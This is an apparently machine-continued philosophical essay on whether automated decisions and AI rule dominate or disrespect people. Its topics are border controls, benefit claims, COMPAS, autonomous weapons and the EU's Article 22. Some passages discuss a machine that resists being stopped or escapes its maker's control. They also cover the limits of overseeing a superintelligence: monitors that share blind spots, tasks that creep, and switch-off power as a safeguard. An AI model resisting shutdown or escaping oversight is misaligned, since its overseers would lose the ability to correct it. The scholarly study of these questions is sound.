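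Another objection is that a system can dominate people even if nobody in it does. Dorothea Gädeke imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as easily as women, but he would be punished effectively if he attacked a man. This difference in standing comes from laws and customs, so women are dominated even when there is no mugger in the park. By the same reasoning, a program that gave newcomers' housing applications half the weight of everyone else's would lower newcomers' standing, even though it has no will. This is a good reason to examine a program's rules, but it isn't an objection to automation as such, because a clerk applying the same rules would lower their standing just as much.

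The case for automation is stronger for simple systems, such as a camera at a traffic light, than for a program that has learned from data to weigh thousands of factors. If two families with the same income and overcrowding get different answers, and nobody can state the rule that separates them, they don't get the predictability that made automation attractive. Nobody in the town hall has favoured one family, but the program's decisions still involve something like the officer's discretion.

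Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone who imagines an automated system sending them to prison will feel deeply uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. Some legal scholars explain this by saying that a human judge and a defendant could have been in each other's places. Sparks and Jayaram answer that the same would be true if a lottery picked children to be rulers for life, and nobody would call that democratic. They think a better explanation is that a defendant can judge a human judge in return. She can blame or resent him, and he can feel it. In a caste system, the lower castes are not supposed to blame the upper ones, and this is part of what gives them inferior status.

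People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to resent it. They can resent its designers, but designers far removed from the decision can more easily say they did not foresee it. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters to a political community, and observe that "Society, after all, isn't like a marriage."

### Could AI take the insult out of border controls?

*Dehumanising Borders* (Branford, 2026) considers whether AI could make people more equal at borders, where the inequality is plain. Branford argues that border controls insult people as well as harming them. To separate the insult from the harm, he imagines two domes with identical resources, joined by one passage. The people of Dome A control the passage. They come and go as they like but keep out the people of Dome B. Dome B's residents lack nothing material, but Dome A still treats them as inferiors.

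Real borders are similar, except that the people they keep out are often also poor. According to the figures Branford cites, Germans need a full visa for only 16 of Africa's 54 countries, while citizens of all 54 need one for Germany. About 22% of African applicants are refused, compared with around 2% of North Americans and Australians. The process adds to the insult, because online forms leave little room for people to explain their circumstances, and refusal letters often repeat the published requirements, so applicants don't learn what was wrong with their application.

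Branford thinks a border that treated applicants as equals would pay attention to their lives and explain its refusals. Defenders of strict borders can reply that this would take far too many staff. AI seems to solve this problem, because a system could interview any number of people at once. It could also apply the same criteria to applicants from every country and consider more details of each person's life than an official has time for.

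Branford takes this possibility seriously but rejects it for two reasons. First, AI systems cannot appreciate the moral context of an interview, and their built-in biases are likely to bring back the old inequalities in a new form. Second, even if the systems work as intended, they would displace relationships between people in which applicants could be recognised as equals.

His worry about bias may weaken as the systems improve, but his worry about relationships would not. The second worry depends on what the machine replaces. An applicant loses something when a program replaces an interviewer who would have listened to her. She loses much less, and may even prefer the program, if it replaces a bored official ticking boxes.

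There is a deeper reason why AI could not remove the insult. Branford argues that the relationship that matters most is between the applicant and the citizens on whose behalf the border operates, and that officials only link the two. If so, replacing the official who deals with the applicant with a machine does not change the citizens' power over the applicant. A Kenyan nurse might get a prompt and courteous refusal from a machine, but German voters could still keep her out, and she would still have no say in the rules. Sparks and Jayaram could agree, since one of their conditions for a program that dominates nobody is that the people subject to it have equal influence over its rules.

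### A dilemma about agency

Sparrow is discussing a machine with a will, while Sparks and Jayaram are discussing machines without one, so both views could be right. But if they are, the objector seems to face a dilemma. If the machine isn't an agent, nobody can be its inferior. If it is an agent with moral status, people can be its inferiors, but refusing it authority because it is a machine looks like the prejudice the objector was trying to avoid.

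If the machine isn't an agent, the residents may still be inferior to the people who control it. One example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Lazar observes that people could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company behind COMPAS can do so by telling its engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another. Defendants have a good complaint about this person's power over them, even though the program isn't their superior.

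Good procedures do not remove this complaint. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post. The board may make those decisions fairer, but that doesn't explain why Meta should make the rules for so much of the world's speech. Abiri also warns of "governance by no one", in which people get no reasons, can't identify who made the rules and have no real chance of getting a decision reconsidered. He uses "legitimacy" to mean public acceptance, so he is predicting that people will resist such a system, not arguing that it wrongs them.

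To see whether it does wrong them, suppose the town's founders installed the housing program, locked it so that nobody could ever change it, and died. No living person controls the program, and it has no will. On Kolodny's account, the residents have no superior, because they are all equally powerless. But unlike people living under old laws, who can repeal them, the residents cannot change the program. They have lost what Lazar calls collective self-determination, the power to shape together the terms on which they live.

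This seems to be a loss of standing, since being a citizen used to include having a say. The founders, and only the founders, may also have wronged people by settling matters permanently for those who could not object. If the residents could unlock the program but have never bothered to, they have much less to complain about.

The dilemma also overlooks machines that are agents but lack moral status. Such a machine might pursue aims, choose among ways of achieving them and resist attempts to stop it, yet feel nothing and have no interests. Lazar suggests that a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise and isn't under anyone else's effective control. It needn't be conscious or morally responsible.

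He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. But Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, says that people's relations with bots can still be reduced to relations with those who design or deploy them, though generative AI may change this. The second claim seems closer to the truth for a chatbot that its maker can retrain or withdraw, but it would not be true of a machine that had escaped its maker's control.

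Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge in a footnote that a highly advanced AI might have something equivalent to a will, but they treat this possibility as remote. If such a machine ran the town and nobody could stop it, the argument from domination would fully apply. If people found a way to remove it, they would not wrong it, because it has no interests. The objector's case is therefore strongest here, since neither side of the dilemma defeats it. It is less clear that the residents would be the machine's *inferiors*, because Kolodny's complaint is about how one person stands to another, and the machine might not rank above anybody even with unchecked power over them.

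### Refusing authority to a machine that matters morally

Suppose instead that the machine running the town has interests that count as much as a person's. The residents then need a reason for removing it that does not depend on its being a machine.

The argument from domination is that nobody should have power that the people subject to it cannot check. A human being who could outwit every court and survive every election would be just as unacceptable as a machine that could, so residents who object to machine rule on this ground are treating like cases alike. Excluding machines from office need not be an insult either. Many countries bar serving judges from sitting in parliament without implying that they are lesser people.

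But this reason doesn't justify excluding every machine. Suppose a machine with moral status is no cleverer than the present mayor, and voters could dismiss it as easily as him. If the residents still refuse to let it stand for office, they need another reason. They might fear that it will copy itself and outvote them. That would justify making all its copies share one vote, but not denying it a vote altogether.

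Another solution would be to build machines that never want authority. Sparrow's strict standard goes further and requires that they be incapable of wanting to act against us. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) identifies a moral problem with designing minds for our convenience. He imagines AI systems with moral status and roughly human intelligence whose only desire is to serve people. They enjoy their work, nobody forces them to do it, and they could leave at any time. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves.

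One of his reasons is that AI servants would have no independent wishes, because whatever they wanted would depend on what some human wanted. He contrasts them with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who is so deferential that she buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack a will of her own, but even she must have some independent wishes.

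His other reason is that the servants' makers chose their desires so that they would be useful to the makers. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, babies of a servile caste get electric shocks when they see flowers, so that they will not waste time on nature as adults. Bales does not think that desires threaten autonomy just because they have causes, since everyone's desires do.

Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's relationships and history, which he admits is controversial. Someone who thinks it depends only on a person's current state of mind will be less troubled by how the servants acquired their desires. He claims only that there is a moral reason against creating willing servants, which other reasons could outweigh, and he leaves open how we should treat them once they exist.

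His argument does not condemn every machine that has no wish to rule. Like many people, a machine might love astronomy, enjoy its friendships and have no taste for power. Bales suspects that a maker can choose a being's goals without damaging its autonomy if the maker aims at the being's flourishing and leaves it free to decide how to pursue that. But a machine with that much freedom might come to want power, so it would not meet Sparrow's standard. Engineers can protect people more securely by fixing what a machine can want, but this leaves the machine less free.

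This conflict is a good reason not to create machines that both matter morally and are too powerful to control. Sparrow also concludes that we should reconsider doing AI research at all if it might lead to superintelligence. If such machines already existed, people could still refuse them authority without turning them into servants.

### When nobody can judge the ruler

Superior ability doesn't give anyone the right to rule, as Estlund's reply to the expert makes clear. But a large enough gap in ability might undermine the arrangements that make other people's authority acceptable. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens are supposed to understand the reasons a government gives, notice when it oversteps, and judge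 how well it has done.

To test what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions have the legal power to suspend or replace it and must regularly reauthorise it. He assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He asks whether the arrangement would meet six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, staying within its remit, and resilience if something goes wrong.

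Rost finds that four of the six fail for reasons that better software would not fix. He thinks institutional design might repair two of them. Independent reviewers could make sure the machine stays within its remit, and several machines could check one another so that not everything depends on one. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are more serious because we don't yet know what would count as success. It is unclear how anyone could justify a decision to people who cannot follow the reasons for it, or what it would mean for them to contest a decision made by something far more capable than they are.

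He distinguishes between hidden reasoning and reasoning that humans cannot understand. A company may keep its program secret, or researchers may lack the tools to see inside it, but both problems could be solved. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent citizen can get through it. A superintelligence might have reasons that no human could follow, even with full access to them.

Rost also expects several safeguards to fail at once. Suppose three bodies oversee an institution and each would miss 30% of serious abuses. If their failures are unrelated, only 2.7% of these abuses will get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if they all rely on the same ability to follow the institution's reasoning, they may miss the same abuses, and then 30% will get past all three, the same share that would get past one body alone.

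The limits on the machine's task might not last either. A legislature that saw the machine monitor treaties well might ask it to manage trade, and then migration. Each step could follow a proper vote, and the legislature could still end up with little to decide.

Rost considers the objection that his result is a foregone conclusion, because he took his conditions from democratic theory and a mind that nobody can understand was bound to fail them. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability, while emergency governments often struggle with the test of correction. This only partly answers the objection, because people run all the institutions that pass. The superintelligence is also hypothetical, and Rost has an interest in making the subject seem important because he directs an organisation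 that studies it.

He may also be asking for comparability between the wrong parties. Most citizens can't judge whether a central bank has set the right interest rate, and a two-year-old can't judge how her parents manage the household. We accept both kinds of authority partly because other people, such as economists or relatives, can judge on their behalf. A superintelligence would be a problem because no human could judge it on anyone's behalf.

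Other machines might do the checking, if people could trust them. Checking an answer is also sometimes much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. If the treaty monitor reported a hidden missile site, inspectors could go and look. But if it recommended a forty-year economic plan, nobody could tell, even afterwards, whether another plan would have been better. Rost suggests restricting such a machine to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

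### Parents, courts and central banks

People already accept the authority of those who know more than they do. Parents, courts and central banks all have considerable power, and few of the people subject to it could do the job better.

| Who has authority | Limits | Answerability | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | The law forbids cruelty, and their authority ends when the child grows up | Relatives, teachers and social workers can ask questions | A court can take the child away |
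| Courts | Judges apply laws they did not make to cases that others bring | Judges give reasons, and a higher court can overturn them | The legislature can change the law, and there are procedures for removing judges |
| Central banks | The law gives them a task, such as keeping inflation low | They publish minutes and testify to the legislature | Politicians can replace their leaders or change their task |

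Branford gives parents and judges as examples of people whose power need not undermine equality. He thinks it depends on whether they pay attention to the standing and reasons of the people they have power over. That is only part of the answer, because a considerate owner also pays attention to his dog, and the dog is still not his equal. Good parents try to make their authority unnecessary, so someone who hoped that a friendly superintelligence would be like a parent would have to explain when people would outgrow its authority. The pets Minsky describes would never outgrow it.

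Central banks are the closest parallel to a machine that governs well. Elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, so many countries let experts set interest rates. As Rost explains, this works because legislators, with help from their own economists, can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target and ask its leaders why or why not. Even if the bank explained itself poorly, its leaders would still have to face these questions and could be removed.

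Rost's example of a ruler who accepted limits is the Roman dictator. In an emergency, Rome could give one man full authority for at most six months, to preserve the constitution, not alter it. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he lived among people who expected him to resign and could have punished him if he had not. In modern states, emergency powers have often outlasted the emergencies.

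None of the three features in the table requires the authority to be human, so the town could keep its planning program and still have all three. Residents would then be no more inferior to the program than they are to a court. The council would set the housing priorities, and the program would only apply them. Families would get reasons they could understand and could appeal to someone with the power to change the result. For one month each year, the council would switch the program off and allocate houses by hand, so that its staff kept the skill and everyone could see that the switch worked.

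The power to revoke matters most, because without it the other safeguards last only as long as the ruler allows. A machine that explained every decision and kept to its task, but that nobody could remove, would still be like the kind master. Residents have a weaker complaint about a program whose reasons are hard to follow if the council can really do without it, because they can insist on better explanations and switch it off until they get them.

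## Judging the objection when a machine decides one person's case

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to decide who gets a disability pension, and the program refuses Marek's claim, correctly under the rules. The elected council approved the program and can switch it off, and auditors check it every year, so it no more makes the townspeople as a body inferior than a court does. Marek says that somebody should at least have looked at his case. His complaint is about what the office owes him as an individual, so the town's control over the program doesn't answer it.

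### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, offers a full defence of complaints like Marek's. She discusses decisions that can change the course of a life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She focuses on cases where someone already has duties to the person affected, as judges have to defendants, doctors to patients, and citizens to one another.

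She doubts that any program could be free of human values, because somebody has to choose what it aims at and which mistakes are acceptable. A bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging each borrower correctly, and its program will then turn away some people who would have repaid. But her main argument allows the machine to be accurate and unbiased, so that human experts would agree with its decisions. It runs roughly as follows:

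1. People are entitled to recognition respect simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision can change the course of someone's life, recognition respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. This means appreciating what the decision will do to that particular life, and taking responsibility for it as one's own.
3. A machine can't do this, and an official who merely reports a machine's conclusion doesn't do it either.
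4. Therefore, when a machine makes such a decision, the person affected does not get recognition respect, even if the decision is right.

Many writers on AI worry about responsibility gaps, in which a machine makes a mistake and it is unclear whom to blame. Susienka's complaint would remain even if a known official answered for every mistake, or if the machine made none, so it passes the residue test. Suppose a clerk phones Marek, reads out the program's refusal and hangs up. On Susienka's view, the clerk would have treated him with more respect if she had considered his file, concluded that he did not qualify, and told him so as her own decision, even though he still would not get the pension.

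Susienka thinks machines can't bear moral weight because they lack self-consciousness, emotions and the shared vulnerability that makes compassion possible. She adds that even if a future machine could bear it, we might still ask whether to hand our duties to something outside the relationships those duties came from. This second reason is weaker, because outsiders can acquire duties by being appointed. Some small Pacific states appoint judges from Australia and New Zealand, who have duties to defendants from the day they take office. A machine that could bear moral weight might acquire duties by appointment too, and anyone who denied this would need a reason other than that it is a machine.

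### What recognition respect requires

Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from Stephen Darwall's essay *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). It means giving proper weight in our decisions to the fact that someone is a person, and we owe it to everyone. Darwall's other kind, appraisal respect, is thinking well of someone for her character or her skill at something. It comes in degrees, and people have to earn it. A judge who despises a fraudster has little appraisal respect for him, but she can still show him recognition respect by hearing him out and not humiliating him.

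Recognition respect therefore depends on how somebody deliberates. If a program doesn't deliberate in the relevant sense, it can't give this respect. But Darwall's definition doesn't specify who has to deliberate, or when. The councillors who approved the benefits program may have spent months considering what a refusal does to a disabled person, and written the rules accordingly. They would then have given proper weight to the fact that claimants are persons, although none of them had heard of Marek. Susienka needs the stronger claim that somebody must consider Marek in particular.

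She supports it partly by criticising statistical judgement. A program that has learned from past data judges people by features they share with others, such as their postcode, and she thinks a person facing a life-changing decision deserves a judgement about their own case. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Finnish tribunal took a similar view of automated credit decisions, stressing that statistics about other people are an inadequate basis for assessing one applicant's creditworthiness.

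Susienka goes too far when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A surgeon would be reckless to ignore that an operation kills one in five patients like hers, and experienced judges also generalise from earlier cases. A more plausible claim is that someone must be open to facts that the categories leave out. Marek can walk 200 metres, which is the test on the form, but afterwards he spends two days in bed. If nobody reads his letter explaining this, he has a good complaint. But the complaint would be weaker if the program took the letter into account, so it is mostly about accuracy.

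Her other reason would still apply however much the program improved. She thinks people at their most vulnerable deserve to have someone see them and take them seriously as an equal. Sending every defendant to the same AI judge would treat them all alike, but none of them would get that recognition.

Human systems also sometimes impose outcomes that nobody chose for the particular person. In England, the law requires a life sentence for every adult murderer. The judge sets the minimum time in prison but doesn't decide whether a life sentence is right for that person. Susienka could consistently object to this too, and would have to if she wanted to treat like cases alike. Her argument would then be about all such outcomes, including those that machines produce.

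### What the people who delegate lose

Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity by giving up some of their agency, or capacity to make moral choices and act on them. With that agency, they give up what the American philosopher John Dewey called "effective responsibility" for their society. Dewey thought democracy depends on faith that every adult has something to contribute, and starts to break down when people feel their contribution makes no difference.

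One of her examples comes from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to tell a frightened nineteen-year-old that he will spend ten years in prison may begin to wonder whether the law is too harsh, while a program could impose the same sentence a thousand times without anyone having to consider that question. Susienka points to jurors who acquit because they think a law unjust, and to Americans who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act.

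This is partly a prediction about what people will do after years of delegating decisions, and Susienka offers no measurements. There might still be other opportunities to question the law, for instance if the council had to read a sample of refusals every month and interview the people concerned. Delegating a hard decision also doesn't always diminish anyone. An official who no longer has to refuse forty sick people a day may have more energy to campaign for better rules.

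The loss to decision-makers is also a poor reason to accept worse decisions about other people, as it was for the official who insisted on deciding who gets dialysis. Susienka's claim about the person who faces the decision seems stronger, because the person owed respect is also the one who might prefer a human judge.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Some lawyers think a defendant needs a human judge because judge and defendant could change places. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) call this role-reversibility. A judge who might one day be a defendant can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and her judgement is then part of how a community governs itself. They suggest that a robot judge would meet this condition only if robots could also be defendants. The criminal jury is their clearest example of role-reversibility,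 since jurors are ordinary citizens who may later need a jury themselves.

They intend this as a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines produce better results in every measurable way. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that being able to change places makes mercy possible, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and cannot be automated.

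Mercy seems difficult to automate. Suppose a program cuts the sentence of every first offender who has a young child. Those offenders are then entitled to the reduction, whereas someone who shows mercy gives up a punishment she was entitled to impose. But if human judges find it easier to imagine themselves in the place of defendants who talk and dress as they do, they will show those defendants more mercy, and the others can complain of unequal treatment.

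Sparks and Jayaram's example of children chosen by lottery to rule for life shows that having had an equal chance of the other role isn't enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a different objection, that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves. On this view, a democracy with human judges needs it, but AI judges might achieve the same ends in another way.

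Whether a program could replace a judge who might one day be a defendant depends on what that exchangeability of roles is for. One purpose is to discourage judges from inventing harsh rules that will never apply to them. A program has no interest in sparing itself, and the legislators who set its rules would be subject to them like everyone else. Another purpose is to give the defendant a judge who knows from her own life how it feels to be afraid or ashamed. A program without experiences can't offer that, although a wealthy judge may also know little about the fears of a man sleeping in his car.

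### Respect that goes both ways

*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* bases its argument on a later idea of Darwall's. If someone is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move without having to persuade him that the world contains less pain when people keep off one another's feet. By making the demand, you claim the authority to make it and treat him as someone who can understand and answer it. Darwall calls this respect second-personal. It is reciprocal, because each person recognises the other's authority to make demands.

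The paper compares a chatbot to Incitatus, the horse that, according to legend, the emperor Caligula wanted to make a consul. The joke is funny from a distance, but it would have humiliated the senators, who would have had to recognise the authority of a colleague that could never recognise theirs. A chatbot can seem to recognise people more convincingly than a horse can, because it produces the words of someone who takes them seriously. According to the paper, a person who sincerely treats a chatbot as an equal lowers herself if it lacks the attitudes those words normally express.

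This doesn't rule out using machines as tools, for example to correct your grammar or find a train. A complaint is different because people who complain usually want somebody to acknowledge the wrong they suffered as well as put it right. A chatbot could arrange Marek's payment, but it couldn't sincerely apologise.

The argument applies better to Marek's appeal than to the original decision. When a program compares his income with a limit, he needn't address it as a person. He can hand in his payslips as he would put coins into a ticket machine. But if the program invites him to explain himself, expresses sympathy and then rejects his explanation, the office has put him in something like the senators' position. A program that made no show of sympathy would avoid this insult, but he would still have no one to hear his complaint.

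### Machines that decide to kill

The most intense debate about machine decisions has been about their use in war. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, examines the argument that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, violate the dignity of the people they kill. The argument is supposed to hold even if the weapons are accurate and don't make wars more frequent.

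Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killing, argued that somebody must consider whether force is necessary in the particular case and "sign off" on it. Otherwise, he thought, the death is arbitrary. The scholars Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz say the wrong lies in how the weapon selects its target, which reduces a person to something for a computer to process. Haiden thinks these writers are really objecting to the absence of consciousness. A sophisticated weapon might do a great deal to preserve human life, perhaps more than a frightened soldier would. But it would have no conscious experience, so it could not appreciate that the man it was aiming at had a life of his own.

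Haiden then asks why a dignified death should require the killer to appreciate this, and finds the usual answers inconclusive:

- Commanders who can kill by releasing a machine may come to see their enemies as vermin. Haiden replies that this might happen but need not, and that governments could require commanders to count and justify every death.
- A victim can't plead with a machine. But engineers could program a weapon to stop when someone throws down his gun, and it might be more reliable than a soldier who wants revenge.
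- Soldiers who leave the killing to machines may lose the chance to act as moral agents. Haiden answers that people still decide whether to launch the weapon.
- Sending a machine may express contempt for the people it kills. Haiden finds this more promising, but he observes that the same act can send different messages. He compares a newspaper that sends a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The pianist might take it as an insult, or he might be glad of a critic with many readers.

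Haiden concludes that these arguments fail to show that autonomous weapons necessarily violate dignity. He leaves the question open because he thinks people must first settle which acts express respect for conscious life. His reply about pleading is persuasive where a machine can recognise surrender. His reply about moral agency is weaker, because a commander who sends a weapon into a city for a week has decided to use lethal force but may have no idea whom it will kill, so nobody has decided that any particular person may be killed.

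The comparison with war also helps narrow Susienka's argument, which she applies mainly to courts, hospitals and public offices. Few people think a shell's victim is treated with more respect because a gunner fired it. But Marek has a reason to want a human to decide his case that an enemy soldier doesn't have, because a benefits office owes him a hearing and soldiers don't owe their enemies one.

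### Officials who don't pay attention

A human decision can involve as little recognition of the person as a machine's. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal were human, but they didn't bear the moral weight of their decisions. If a tired official decides Marek's case by copying the result from a table, Marek gets no more recognition than the program gave him.

*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* replies that a human official is at least able to care. Helpdesk workers often recite company policy mechanically, but some stop and try to help, and a chatbot's friendly words can't express any such attitude. This is a reason to prefer a system with people in it, but a claimant whose official paid him no attention didn't get respect merely because she could have given it.

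Solove and Matsumi (2024) give another reply to those who say that human decisions are worse. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that automation changes the decision by favouring what can be counted. For example, an office that once asked whether Marek could hold down a job may end up asking how many metres he can walk, because that is easier to enter. This is a strong objection to many existing systems, but it would weaken if programs became better at weighing things that are hard to count.

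One possible compromise is to put an official in charge of the machine. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes human oversight as central to efforts around the world to regulate such systems. But Solove and Matsumi observe that people often review algorithmic output badly, like the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions. Susienka doubts that reviewers would often overrule a machine, because they face psychological and structural pressures to go along with it. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a study for the Council of Europe, that supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

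So if Susienka is right about what people deserve, a right to a human decision has to be a right to an attentive one. The official must have time to read the file, and must be willing and able to reach a different answer from the machine's. Providing this costs more than only requiring an official's signature.

### Tasioulas and Huq on the right to a human decision

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, defends leaving some decisions to people by comparing a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. Patients mostly want a correct diagnosis, and it matters little to them whether a doctor or a program produced it. But he thinks a robot judge would sacrifice reciprocity between fellow citizens, which he regards as central to the rule of law, even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's. The machine doesn't share in human solidarity, and nobody can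 hold it accountable as they could a human judge. It may also be unable to give the defendant reasons that he can understand as reasons for imprisoning him.

Susienka's argument, which includes doctors, need not conflict with the cancer example because the two involve different decisions. Whether a tumour is malignant is a question of fact. A hospital deciding whether to pay for one patient's treatment when it could treat three others instead has to consider what it owes to each of them. A patient can welcome a program's diagnosis and still want a person to face her when the hospital makes that decision.

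Tasioulas also argues that some questions have several acceptable answers, because the values involved can't be measured on a single scale. A judge deciding on bail has to consider the chance that the defendant will abscond, how serious the charge is, and what detention would do to his children. Two careful judges may disagree without either being wrong. Critics who treat every such disagreement as error, or "noise", therefore exaggerate how badly people decide. Still, a defendant sentenced to two years may find it hard to accept that another judge would have given him 18 months. Tasioulas admits that judges' freedom is difficult to balance against the demand to treat like cases alike.

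The American law professor Aziz Huq thinks we should demand better machines instead. (Susienka cites him as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but he rejects a general right of this kind.) In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for it:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves and offering reasons.
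- Machine decisions might be badly reasoned or pay too little attention to the individual.
- Machine decisions might harm society more widely, for instance by changing who has power.

He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He adds that human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to, because people design every machine and choose its data, so the dispute is about *when* people take part. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also summarises the point that we have no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to correct.

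Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which covers fair procedure, privacy and equality as well as calibration in the statistical sense. A program is statistically well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 80 of every 100 claims it rates as 80% likely to be valid are valid. Huq also warns against abandoning a good tool out of distrust. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a program that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. The people who took over the search found far fewer.

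A pipe has no claim to respect, however, and Huq makes an exception for decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgements, which he thinks machines should not make. This brings him closer to Tasioulas than their conclusions suggest. They would probably disagree most about bail, which Huq counts among the predictive judgements that machines could feasibly make. Tasioulas denies that it is only a prediction. If he is right, bail seems to fall under Huq's own exception.

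Huq's best argument concerns people who never complain. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* illustrates it with MiDAS, a system that Michigan began using in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. MiDAS falsely accused people in roughly 34,000 of the 40,195 cases that it flagged by itself, or about 85%. The share of false accusations was lower when officials worked with the system, but it was still about 44%.

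Individual appeals might also help the wrong people. Educated families are more likely to appeal against a disappointing exam grade, even when the grade is right, and a soft-hearted reviewer may raise it. A poorer student whose grade is wrong may not know how to appeal. Psyche therefore recommends regular audits of the whole system rather than individual lawsuits. An audit would find the error that the poorer student never reported, but it wouldn't give Marek anyone to talk to, so a benefits office could offer both audits and a person to talk to.

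### Ten thousand benefit claims

How many more wrong decisions result from offering a human hearing depends on who asks for one and what the reviewers do. Suppose Marek's office receives 10,000 claims a year. Human officials would decide 800 of them wrongly (8%), and the program would decide 500 wrongly (5%). If officials decided every claim from the start, they would make 300 more mistakes than the program, and some disabled people would not get money they were entitled to.

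The office could instead let the program decide first and give a human hearing to anyone who asks. Suppose 1,000 claimants ask, and the program had decided 400 of their cases wrongly. The remaining 100 mistakes are among the other 9,000 claims, which nobody reviews.

| What the reviewers do | Mistakes left in the 1,000 reviewed cases | Mistakes in the other 9,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide afresh and get 8% wrong | 1,000 × 0.08 = 80 | 100 | 180 |
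| Miss half of the program's 400 mistakes, and wrongly overturn 8% of its 600 correct decisions | 200 + 48 = 248 | 100 | 348 |
| Always endorse the program | 400 | 100 | 500 |

In the best case, the hearings correct 320 mistakes, so respect and accuracy don't conflict. In the worst case, the office pays for 1,000 hearings and corrects no mistakes. The claimants don't get recognition either, because no reviewer considers a different answer.

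The best result generously assumes that reviewers are as accurate with disputed cases, which are probably harder, as officials are with ordinary ones, and that the program's answer doesn't influence them. In the second row, the program's answer does influence the reviewers, but they still catch 200 mistakes.

All three rows also depend on claimants being good at recognising mistakes. Of those who asked for a hearing, 40% had a wrong decision, compared with about 1% of those who didn't. If people asked at random, only 50 of the 1,000 would have a wrong decision. Reviewers who got 8% wrong would leave 80 mistakes, raising the total from 500 to 530. With such reviewers, hearings reduce the total only if more than 80 of the 1,000 original decisions were wrong.

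The sums count every mistake equally. People the program wrongly paid have no reason to ask for a hearing, so many of the 100 unreviewed mistakes may be overpayments, which are less serious than leaving a disabled person without an income. If they are instead wrongful refusals of people too ill to appeal, the office should look for those cases itself.

A right to a human decision can therefore take several forms, with very different consequences. A ban on machine decisions would lead to 800 mistakes here. A right to opt out beforehand would raise the average risk of a mistake from 5% to 8% for each person who used it, which she might reasonably accept in return for a hearing. A right of appeal could reduce the mistakes to 180. When a wrong decision would mostly harm others, as when a court releases a dangerous man, the person who wants a human decision can't accept the extra risk on their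 behalf.

A claimant could instead demand a machine, on the grounds that it makes fewer mistakes. Susienka would not stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because human judges in their country had long treated people like them unfairly. But she thinks the wish should prompt a society to ask why people trust one another so little. She leaves public discussion to settle which decisions the right should cover, and expects them to concern liberty, health and close relationships.

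### What European law grants

The European Union has gone further than most places in writing this idea into law. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Orwat and colleagues, the original purpose of this right was to protect people from being treated as mere objects.

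An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards. Orwat and colleagues conclude that the article mostly regulates when full automation is allowed.

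The word "solely" might let an organisation escape the rule by having someone sign the computer's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

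*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

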